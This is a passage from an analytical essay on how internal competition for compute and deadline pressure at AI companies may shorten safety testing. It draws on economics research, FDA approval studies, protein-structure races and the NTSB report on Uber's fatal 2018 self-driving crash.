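OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, and Kahn reports no answer from Altman or Brockman about the 20%. The two did reply to Leike on social media, thanking him and writing that safety work had to rise "to match the stakes of each new model". They favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Kahn's sources were close to the team, so they may have had grievances. They also had reasons to stay anonymous, since some feared for their jobs and others for their shares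 in the company. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike said under his own name that compute was short, so the team probably received much less than most readers of the announcement would have expected.

OpenAI's safety work has used more compute since then, though it is hard to say how much. Brockman told Stratechery that a great deal of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment, but he gave no number. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) also reported the 20% overhead for monitoring, which is separate from the old promise to the Superalignment team. That team was meant to do research on models that didn't exist yet.

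A company that wants to give safety research more computing power has to take it from other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among safety research, customers and capability research, which makes models more powerful. In the model, a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long progress is delayed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, and moving more of it early on, cut the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. When the starting probability was 25%, it fell to 14%. Also taking compute from capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point in the baseline case.

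The percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody knows. The more useful idea is that a safety team could draw on the chips that serve customers, as well as competing with the people building the next model. That may be harder in practice than in Gan's model, since Google treats its customer contracts as untouchable. The lab in the model also has nobody lobbying for a larger share.

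### What economists expect from such contests

In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explained why executives can't just ignore this sort of lobbying. The people who want a resource often know most about how they would use it, so an executive who refused to listen would decide without that information. But if employees know that executives will listen, they will spend time improving their case and may withhold information that weakens it. Milgrom and Roberts called these efforts influence activities. The company loses the work that employees would otherwise have done, and it may also base its decision on worse information.

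An AI team could have reason to keep quiet about a doubtful test result, and the team that ran the test may be the only one that knows of it. Milgrom and Roberts argued that an organisation can sometimes do better by limiting its leaders' discretion, because there is little point in lobbying someone who can't change the outcome. They argued this can be true even though a fixed rule will occasionally give the wrong answer. A rule that stops managers from diverting the safety budget to other work would be one example.

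Jeremy Stein was more optimistic about executives. *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997) treats a company as a small capital market, in which the head office collects money and hands it out again. Even if the total is fixed, the head office can create value by moving money from a decent project to a better one, which Stein called winner-picking. It does this best when the projects are similar, because an executive who is too enthusiastic about a whole field will overrate every project in it but may still rank them correctly.

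On this view, a team's failure to get chips doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. Pachocki may have been right about Tworek's idea, in which case refusing it was good management. Stein's condition is harder to meet for safety research. Two attempts to improve a language model can be compared on the same benchmark, but the result of a successful safety project may be that an accident doesn't happen, so an executive has no common scale for ranking it against them.

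Two papers from 2000 explained how winner-picking could fail. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, David Scharfstein and Stein considered division managers who can spend time either running their division or improving their bargaining position with the chief executive. Managers of weak divisions lobby more because they have less to lose by neglecting their ordinary work. The chief executive, who is also spending other people's money, appeases them with a larger investment budget. In *The Cost of Diversity*, Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales studied diversified American companies between 1980 and 1993. Companies whose divisions differed more in resources and opportunities tended to direct more of their investment to divisions with poor prospects.

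Later work cast doubt on the evidence. Researchers usually can't observe a division's investment opportunities directly, so they estimate them from the market value of independent companies in the same industry. Toni Whited (2001) showed that errors in this kind of measure could make companies appear to invest badly, and found no good evidence that they did after correcting for those errors. Judith Chevalier (2004) found that companies that later merged already showed similar investment patterns before the merger, when no common head office could have been moving money between them. Vojislav Maksimovic and Gordon Phillips (2002) used data on individual factories and found that the growth of most conglomerates was consistent with efficient use of resources.

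The 2000 papers describe head offices that give too much to weak divisions. Researchers at Google and OpenAI complain of the opposite problem, that their leaders put nearly everything into the strongest project and leave little for the rest.

Research on personal influence fits the AI cases better. Markus Glaser, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Zacharias Sautner (2013) studied the budgets of one multinational conglomerate and found that when it had unexpected cash, the more powerful managers got more of it, and their units later performed worse. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura (2013) found that division managers with social ties to the chief executive received more capital. In badly governed companies this looked like favouritism, but where a division was hard to judge from outside, the ties seemed to help by giving the chief executive better information. The sources who said that Superalignment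 lost its case for computing power when it lost Sutskever were describing this kind of influence. Neither study covered chips or safety testing, so they show only that personal influence can affect how large companies divide money.

### A contest between two equal teams

A simple model, based on work by the economist Gordon Tullock, shows how a contest can be expensive even when the result is perfectly fair. Two teams compete for compute worth V to either of them. Team 1 puts effort x₁ into winning it, team 2 puts in x₂, and leaders divide the compute in proportion. Team 1 therefore ends up with:

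V × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁

Team 1 keeps adding effort until one more unit of effort gains it only one more unit of compute, which happens when V × x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. Team 2 is in the same position, so both choose the same effort x. The condition becomes V/(4x) = 1, so each team puts in V/4 units of effort.

If V is 100, each team puts in 25 units of effort and gets compute worth 50. If neither had made any effort and the leaders had split the compute evenly, each would also have got 50. The contest has used up 50 units of effort without changing how much compute either team gets.

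The teams can't easily agree to stop. Suppose each promises to spend only 1 unit, for a net gain of 49. If one team secretly spends 9 instead, it gets 90% of the compute and a net gain of 81, and the other team can anticipate this.

| Contest for compute worth 100 | Effort per team | Total effort | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal teams | 25 | 50 | 50% each |
| Five equal teams | 16 | 80 | 20% each |
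| Ten equal teams | 9 | 90 | 10% each |
| Two teams, one of which values the compute at 50 | 22.2 and 11.1 | 33.3 | 67% and 33% |

When more teams compete, they waste more effort on lobbying in total, although each team lobbies less. They waste less when one side is much stronger, because the weaker side gives up sooner. A company that openly favours its main language model may therefore have less lobbying than one that keeps every team hoping for more computing power, but it may also lose people like Dai and Tworek.

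The effort teams put into competing for compute could come out of testing. Suppose each of two teams has 40 units of time for tests, and each unit has a 5% chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw. With all 40 units, a team finds its flaw 87% of the time. If it uses 25 units to compete for compute, the remaining 15 give it a 54% chance of finding the flaw. If both teams do this, the chance that at least one misses its flaw rises from 24% to 71%, but the company's leaders still see the same even split of compute.

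The problem gets worse if a team doesn't bear all the harm from a flaw it misses. Suppose an hour of skipped testing hurts the team only half as much as it hurts the company, because customers or other departments would suffer most of the damage. Each team would then want to spend 50 units on the contest. It has only 40, so it spends them all on the contest and does no testing.

The model assumes that both teams know what the compute is worth, that they are equally persuasive, and that leaders respond only to effort, which may not be true in real companies. It also assumes that the effort produces nothing useful, but a team that builds a working demonstration to impress its leaders learns something about its system, and the leaders learn which project is better. The team might also take the time from its evenings or from a task other than safety testing. None of the accounts from Google,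 OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft describes a team that dropped a safety test to win chips, so the claim that teams do this remains a plausible guess.

The result also depends on what leaders reward. If they gave teams compute partly for finding flaws in their own models, teams would compete by testing more, and the rivalry would make the company safer. Public evidence suggests that leaders mostly reward revenue and progress on the main model.

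## How computing power already granted creates pressure to show results

A team that wins a share of compute has to keep competing for it, because leaders will review the team's budget again in a few months. The team may lose chips that it leaves idle, which gives it a reason to run something whether or not the work is ready. If a project has already used a great deal of compute, the team may also press on because stopping would mean admitting that the compute was wasted. Either pressure can occur without the other, as when a team rushes to use chips it received last week, or when a team with a secure budget refuses to give up on a project it has pursued for years.

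### Budgets that expire

US federal agencies generally lose any money they haven't committed by the end of the financial year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that agencies' spending on outside suppliers in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week accounted for almost 9% of the year's spending on those suppliers.

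Year-end IT projects had substantially lower quality ratings. A late rush isn't necessarily wasteful, since a careful official might keep money back for emergencies and spend whatever is left. But these officials may have been funding ideas they had earlier thought too weak, or they may have had too little time to plan. Lack of time is the more worrying explanation for an AI company, because a hurried team is more likely to skip a check.

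Liebman and Mahoney also analysed the gains from letting agencies carry unspent money into the next year. In a made-up example, an official has 10 left in September and can buy either a hurried project worth 6 now or a well-planned one worth 15 next year. The official will buy the hurried project if the money expires, because 6 is better than nothing, but will wait if the money carries over. Both choices are sensible, so replacing the official wouldn't solve the problem.

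Unlike money, an hour of a chip's time can't be saved for next year, so a company gains nothing by leaving the chip idle, and a last-minute experiment may be a good use of it. The closest a team can come to carrying over its budget is to get a promise of chips later, which some other team would then have to do without. OpenAI's "flex" compute, which researchers could request between quarterly reviews, could in principle have supplied those later chips. But a team that expects leaders to refuse such requests, as they routinely did with the Superalignment team, has no reason to hand back chips it isn't using.

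The federal study also looks at purchases, which are harder to reverse than most experiments with a model. A team can stop a bad run after an hour. The study supports the claim that expiring budgets make people hurry and choose worse projects, but it is only weak evidence that they would lead to an unsafe release.

### Keeping the chips busy

A reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk commented that leaders at AI companies set each research team's compute budget in advance, and that teams avoid idle chips by always queuing enough experiments to use nearly 100% of their budget. The reader was disputing the idea that companies move chips freely between research and serving customers. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the practice would make sense for a company that has paid for expensive chips.

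High use has a cost for anyone who needs chips at short notice. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, jobs arrive at random, vary randomly in length and run one at a time in order of arrival. If the chips are busy for a fraction u of the time, the average wait before a job starts is:

u/(1 − u) × the average length of a job

| Share of time the chips are busy | Average wait if the average job takes one day |
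|---|---|
| 50% | 1 day |
| 80% | 4 days |
| 90% | 9 days |
| 95% | 19 days |
| 99% | 99 days |

Raising chip use from 90% to 95% gets only about 6% more work done but more than doubles the wait for a job to start. If somebody notices odd behaviour and wants to run an extra evaluation, the result may not arrive until after the release date. Real clusters run many jobs at once and can let an urgent one go first, so actual waits should be much shorter. But somebody has to give the evaluation priority over another team's experiment, or keep some chips in reserve. David Ryan's program in *Avogadro Corp* was using up this kind of reserve.

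A team under pressure to use its chips could use them for more testing, which would do no harm. It could also let AI agents work for longer than they did in testing, and might then rely on abilities that nobody has tested.

A company that ranked its staff by how much they used AI would create a similar incentive for individuals. The easiest way to climb the ranking would be to give agents more work, including unnecessary work, and interrupt them less. The company's monitors would then have more activity to check, and managers could mistake the extra use for extra output. This argument is based on incentives rather than evidence from a particular company.

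### Compute that a company must pay for

Pressure on a team can also start with the company's own commitments to buy compute. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI told investors its computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. It planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and had already identified more than 8 of them.

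A company that signs a contract for computing capacity years ahead may have to pay for it whether or not its products sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in December 2025 that some companies "pull the risk dial too far". Kim drew the opposite lesson from the following months, when Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion. Kim found that Anthropic's Claude models were often unavailable because demand was too high.

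Buying too much compute puts pressure on teams because the company needs revenue to pay for it, and buying too little makes teams compete harder for what the company has. OpenAI emphasised shortage in its memo to investors, calling compute "a product constraint". It also meant the memo to persuade investors that spending heavily on capacity was wise, so the memo's comparison with Anthropic isn't neutral.

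In theory, a bill that a company can't avoid shouldn't affect when it releases a model. Suppose it owes 100 for chips this year, and releasing a month early would bring in 10. It owes the 100 either way, so leaders only have to decide whether the extra 10 justifies the extra risk. But if the company could run out of cash, a month's delay might endanger the whole business, and leaders could reasonably give much more weight to the 10. Long contracts should therefore create the most pressure to release early at companies that depend on new investment or rapid growth to pay their bills.

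### Staw's experiment on escalation

Economists say that people should ignore money they can't recover and compare only future costs and benefits. But people often put more into a failing course of action because they have already put in so much, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), the usual starting point on the subject, describes an experiment in which 240 business students played an executive making investments.

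*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) describes a task in which a company with falling income can give an extra $10 million to only one of two development programmes, one for consumer products and one for industrial products. Five years later, the company has another $20 million, which an executive can divide freely between the two.

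Staw had some students make the original choice themselves and told the others that somebody else had made it. In each group, he told some students that the chosen programme had done well and the other badly, and told the rest the reverse. Students gave far more of the second sum to a failing programme if they had chosen it themselves. Everyone who saw a failing programme had the same reason to doubt it, so the difference suggests that people were trying to justify their own decision.

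Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the result. Białek and colleagues used a Polish translation of the same story with 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had. Participants gave more money to successful programmes, and it made no detectable difference whether they had made the original choice. Only 11% split the money equally, so most people don't seem to have been answering carelessly. But the researchers didn't ask people who made the first choice to justify it in writing, as Staw had, and writing a justification might have strengthened the students' commitment. AI researchers who want chips presumably have to make a case for their project too, so Staw's version may be closer to their situation.

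The other attempts to replicate Staw's experiment also had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which people should escalate most and found that participants either reduced their commitment or divided the money about equally. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose methods the researchers registered in advance, found partial support for Staw. His experiment isn't strong enough evidence to support a prediction about AI companies by itself.

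### What larger reviews found

Better evidence comes from *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014), which combines about 100 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013. It examines how money already spent affects later decisions, which is only one possible cause of escalation. In decisions about continuing a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, someone who has sunk a lot of money into a project will be keener to continue than someone who has sunk little or none about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if past spending had no effect.

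The tendency to continue a project because of what has already been spent on it is moderate, and it varied between experiments far more than chance could explain. Roth and colleagues calculated that about 75 further results showing no effect would reduce the average effect for continuing projects to 0.2. Many of the experiments used students and imaginary situations. In a computer game by Friedman and colleagues, where players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, most players ignored what they had already spent on the journey.

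Research suggests that AI teams could be more vulnerable than average to the sunk cost effect. The effect on continuing a project was larger when a long time separated the first decision from the next, and people with economic training weren't clearly better at resisting it. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, which pooled 20 experiments, also found a stronger effect for IT projects. Developing an AI model is a long IT project, but these findings don't show how experienced researchers behave when they can examine real test results.

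However, in an experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that people eventually stopped escalating, and that having another investment available limited how far they escalated. Compute always has another use, and rival teams have good reason to remind leaders of it. Competition between teams may waste effort, but it could also help a company abandon bad projects sooner.

Continuing an expensive project can also be sensible. Suppose a training run has used 90 of the 100 units of compute it needs, and the finished model will be worth 30 units. The company would have been wrong to start, but it should now finish, because 10 more units will produce a model worth 30. An outsider who saw only the total compute could easily mistake this for escalation. Some researchers similarly argue that the experiments often fail to separate a reluctance to waste money from a desire to finish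 something nearly complete.

Finishing a model doesn't commit the company to releasing it. Escalation would be dangerous if people treated the cost of training as a reason to release the model despite a bad test result. A team that has spent a year on a model may be too ready to believe that the test is faulty. In Staw's experiment the same person made both funding decisions, whereas at a company like OpenAI teams ask for compute and senior leaders divide it. The leaders may find it easier to stop a project than the builders would, provided the builders tell them how it is going.

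### A release decision with numbers

A team without any psychological bias can still make a choice that is bad for the company. Suppose a company can release a model now or test it for another month. The extra testing would cost the company 10 and reduce the chance of an accident costing 600 from 5% to 2.5%. The expected loss from an accident would fall from 30 to 15, saving more than the testing costs, so the company should wait.

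The team that built the model has different incentives, because it would bear only 5% of the damage. Waiting therefore saves the team 5% of 15, or 0.75. But if it has nothing to show at the next review, it will lose an allocation of compute worth 8, so it does better by releasing now. It would wait only if it bore more than 8/15, or about 53%, of the damage.

| Situation | What the team saves by waiting | What it forfeits | Its choice |
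|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.75 | 8 | Release |
| Accident costs ten times as much | 7.5 | 8 | Release |
| Team bears 60% of the loss | 9 | 8 | Wait |
| Company guarantees 95% of the allocation | 0.75 | 0.4 | Wait |

Even an accident costing 6,000 wouldn't change the team's choice, although the company would then save 150 by waiting. No company could realistically make a small team bear half the cost of a major accident. Guaranteeing the team's compute while testing continues would be easier. Leaders would have to protect just over 90% of the allocation, and other teams would have fewer chips in the meantime.

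Senior leaders usually decide on a major release, but they may depend on the team to tell them how useful another month of testing would be. If that month costs 10 and an accident costs 600, testing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than about 1.7 percentage points (10 divided by 600). If a month would actually reduce the risk from 5% to 2.5%, but the team says 3.5%, the apparent saving is 9 instead of 15, and the leaders will release the model. An error of one percentage point is enough to reverse the decision, and nobody can estimate the chance of a rare accident that precisely.

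The example treats the team as entirely selfish. Most engineers would care about hurting strangers and might also worry about their reputation, which has the same effect as bearing more of the loss. An accident might also end the team's project. All else equal, the team would wait if an accident would make it lose future work worth more than 290, about 36 times the allocation at stake. The people behind a company's main model might have that much to lose, but a small team that may not survive the next review almost certainly doesn't.

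The calculation doesn't include what the company spent on training. Waiting saves 15 and costs 10 whether the model cost 50 or 500 to build. If leaders release the model early because it was expensive, they are escalating their commitment to it.

### Why a large investment can encourage caution

An expensive model can also give leaders a reason to be careful, because an accident might destroy its value. If the accident in the example also forced the company to withdraw a model that would have earned another 400, the total loss would be 1,000 and the month of testing would save 25. Unlike the cost of training, those future earnings are a good reason to change the decision.

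Companies sometimes hold back expensive work, as OpenAI did when it delayed its largest training run and Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. These cases don't fit a strong version of the escalation argument, in which heavy spending makes release almost inevitable. But they do fit the release example, where the company has a reason to wait that the team lacks.

The cancellation of Sora is a different test because OpenAI had already released the video generator. The Sora app came out in September 2025 and reached the top of the iPhone App Store. About six months later, on 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that web and app access was to end on 26 April, and access for outside developers on 24 September. A deal to create videos with Disney's characters also collapsed, according to a Hollywood Reporter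 story cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app*.

Sora was expensive to run, but estimates of the cost vary widely. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) puts it at about $1 million a day, while BGR's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down Sora* mentions reports that it could be over $15 million a day. Over six months, that would be roughly $180 million or $2.7 billion. OpenAI told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*).

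On either figure, OpenAI gave up a prominent product after spending a lot of money on it, so escalation of commitment can be resisted. The case also resembles McCain's result, because OpenAI had another use for the chips. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI was putting chips and business products ahead of experimental bets as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. OpenAI kept the research team but moved the team's focus to simulating the physical world for robotics.

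Sora is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would abandon a project because it was dangerous. Copyright holders had objected to the app, but OpenAI gave focus and demand for compute as its reasons, not safety. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described Sora as unprofitable and linked the change of strategy to a possible public share offering. A harder test would be a model that made a lot of money but had a possible flaw, because competition for chips would favour keeping it.

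Sora's closure may even have increased the pressure on other teams at OpenAI. Sora lost its compute despite being one of the company's best-known products. A team with a smaller audience could reasonably conclude that it needed to show revenue or progress on the main model before the next review.

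## How deadlines and pay for visible output shorten testing

A team that needs to show revenue or progress by the next review has to decide how much time to spend on testing. Its leaders can easily see whether a feature shipped on time. It is much harder for them to judge whether the team searched carefully for faults, because a short list of faults could mean either a safe product or a careless search. If leaders reward what they can see, the team has a reason to test less, even if nobody tells it to.

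### When only one of two tasks earns a reward

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom analyzed what happens when an employee has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. They began with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the narrow skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some teachers might also cheat, as one in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

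Suppose a software team is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and will divide the time however its manager asks, which is 25 hours of building and 15 of testing. The company then introduces a bonus for each feature that ships. Only building now earns extra money, so a team that cares only about pay and effort will spend all its time building, and it may also work longer hours. If the product is worthless without any testing, the company has paid more for a worthless product. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in this extreme case the company does best to pay a fixed salary with no bonus.

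Usually the team would still do some testing. Suppose each extra hour of building takes k hours away from testing, and the company can measure building perfectly but can't measure testing. The best bonus for an hour of building is then:

bonus = value of an hour of building − k × value of an hour of testing

The company should pay for what it gains, minus the testing it loses. (The full formula makes the bonus smaller still if the measure of output is unreliable and employees dislike risk.) If an hour of building is worth 6 to the company and an hour of testing is worth 10, the best bonus depends heavily on k:

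| Effect of an extra hour of building | k | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Takes half an hour from testing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Leaves testing unchanged | 0 | 6 |
| Leads to an extra half-hour of testing | −0.5 | 11 |

If testing were worth 14 an hour, the best bonus in the top row would be −1. The company would gain by penalising output it wants, because producing that output takes too much time away from testing.

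A strong reward for shipping therefore reduces testing only under three conditions. Shipping and testing have to compete for the same effort, which they might not do if engineers had a tool that automatically tested all new code. The company has to be much worse at measuring testing than at measuring output. And the team has to be willing to do some testing without a reward, since otherwise there would be no testing for the bonus to reduce. The last condition probably holds for most engineers, who would rather not release something broken.

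Construction contracts suggest how this applies to deadlines. Clauses that reward builders for finishing on time are common in commercial construction but surprisingly rare in home remodelling, where a delay can also be very disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom attributed this to commercial work being more standardised, which lets the buyer specify and check its quality. A homeowner who pays for speed may get careless work and not find out until later. The economists acknowledged another possible reason, that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would void the deadline.

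One solution in the model is to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the hard-to-measure tasks to someone else on a roughly fixed salary. An AI company could then reward its builders for shipping without tempting them to take time from testing. But the builders would still have a reason to dispute the testers' results, and the model assumes that the company can separate the tasks cleanly.

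### Measured effects outside AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs since 1992. A revision in 1997 set them at 10 months for a standard review and 6 for a priority one. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) studied whether the deadlines affected safety. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used approval times for every drug with a new active ingredient that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They found that the agency approved many drugs right before the deadline, and that those drugs later had more safety problems. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that more flexible deadlines and steadier funding for the FDA might make drugs safer.

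The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, called the differences between the two sets of data large. He also said the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. That leaves few drugs in the other group, so the comparison is fragile. Suppose 85 of 100 drugs win approval just before the deadline, and 9 of them prove dangerous, compared with 1 of the other 15. The rates are 10.6% and 6.7%. If one of the 9 has the wrong approval date and belongs in the other group, the rates become 9.5% and 12.5%, and the conclusion reverses.

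The researchers later corrected their data, and Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines, and linked those approvals to more market withdrawals, severe safety warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the new result too, in *Time Enough for Safety*. Any study of this kind is hard to interpret because a drug with ambiguous trial results may take longer to review and also be more dangerous. Its approval would then tend to come near the deadline even if nobody had hurried. The pile-up of decisions seems well established, since even the FDA's defender described it, but its effect on safety is still uncertain.

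Stronger evidence comes from structural biology, where scientists compete to be the first to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, an archive that gives each structure objective quality scores. Most fields have no such measure, so researchers can't easily tell careful work from hurried work.

Hill and Stein start with a scientist who must decide how long to keep improving a project. Another month makes the work better but gives a rival another month to publish first. Suppose quality grows with the square root of the months spent, and the work is worthless once a rival has published it. The scientist should stop when the percentage gain in quality from waiting a little longer equals the risk of losing the race in that time. If the risk is 5% a month, the scientist should stop after 10 months. Doubling the risk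 to 10% cuts that to 5 months and lowers quality by 29%. These numbers are made up, but they show why a sensible scientist who cares about quality would still hurry.

More promising projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work the most. The data fit this prediction, because scientists finished higher-potential structures faster and at lower quality.

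Hill and Stein found that the link between a protein's importance and low-quality structures was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. If the only cause were that important proteins are harder to study, the link should have been just as strong for these scientists. They may also differ from other scientists in their equipment, experience or other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive's founding in 1971. The wide range suggests that the total cost is much less certain than the tendency to rush.

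Financial targets may have a similar effect on physical safety. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) used injury data from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011 to compare American companies that met or only just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. A company that barely beats a forecast is more likely to have made a special effort to reach it. According to the trade publication OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at the others, which makes the injury rate 12.5% higher.

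The comparison group makes it less likely that weak finances alone caused the injuries, because companies that missed their forecasts should then have had the highest injury rates. Caskey and Ozel also found that the higher injury rates were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include spending on safety. In *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study say* (2017), Ozel said that managers "might decide to risk injuries" for the sake of investors. But the study can't show what any manager was thinking. Some of these companies will have landed just above the forecast by luck, and a sudden rush of orders could both cause more injuries and slightly raise profits.

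Pressure from investors can also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a profit forecast gives managers a number to reach, while an analyst who asks about injuries makes safety more visible. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the analyst's questions help measure the neglected task.

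### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own sensors and software. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

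| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Predicted no path into the car's way |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Assumed the object was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, changing several times | Assumed it was stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle | Assumed it was stationary, then moving along the next lane |
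| 1.5 | An unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The sensors had detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

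Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it was concerned that the system would detect emergencies that didn't exist and make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the system didn't alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

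Volvo had built its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking into the car, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged a similar crash on a closed course, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

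These design choices left the car dependent on its driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

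The board looked beyond the driver's actions and noted that people are very bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails, and that they get worse as the machine improves. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the driver had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road, and the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that this was an operational decision that let it increase the number of test vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining driver more to do and removed a safeguard, because a second person might have noticed the danger or reminded the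 driver to watch the road.

This decision resembles the multitask problem. A manager can count cars on the road more easily than the hazards that a bored driver would miss. Uber could have measured attention much better than it did, since every car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In reviews between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones, and Uber dismissed half of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of the driver in the Tempe crash. She had received a reward for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017.

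The board blamed an inadequate safety culture for Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their inattention. The group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or manager who worked only on safety. The head of operations was responsible both for running the test cars and for deciding whether running them was safe. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for splitting jobs would apply to these two duties. The board found that Herzberg's decision to cross there, while probably impaired by drugs, also contributed to the crash, as did Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

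Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months later, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a system that alerted inattentive drivers. It set up a separate safety department and stopped delaying emergency braking. It also changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority, so that Volvo's safety system could stay on. The incompatibility had been a real engineering problem, but Uber solved it once it chose to take the time.

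Press accounts have also described pressure on the team to prepare a demonstration ride for Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017. If these accounts are right, the team had a deadline and an audience that mattered for its future. But neither the board's findings nor its statement of probable cause mentions a demonstration. Investigators established that Uber removed safeguards and failed to check on its drivers while expanding its tests, though not that a deadline led it to do so.

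### Applying the evidence to AI teams

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model probably applies to some AI tests and not others. A coding evaluation gives the company a score to advertise, so a team in a hurry will probably still run it. Slow, open-ended searches for strange behaviour are more likely to be cut short, because they use the same engineers and chips as the rest of the work and the best possible result is to find nothing. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, in which the short deadline encouraged people to look for blatant failures, is consistent with this.

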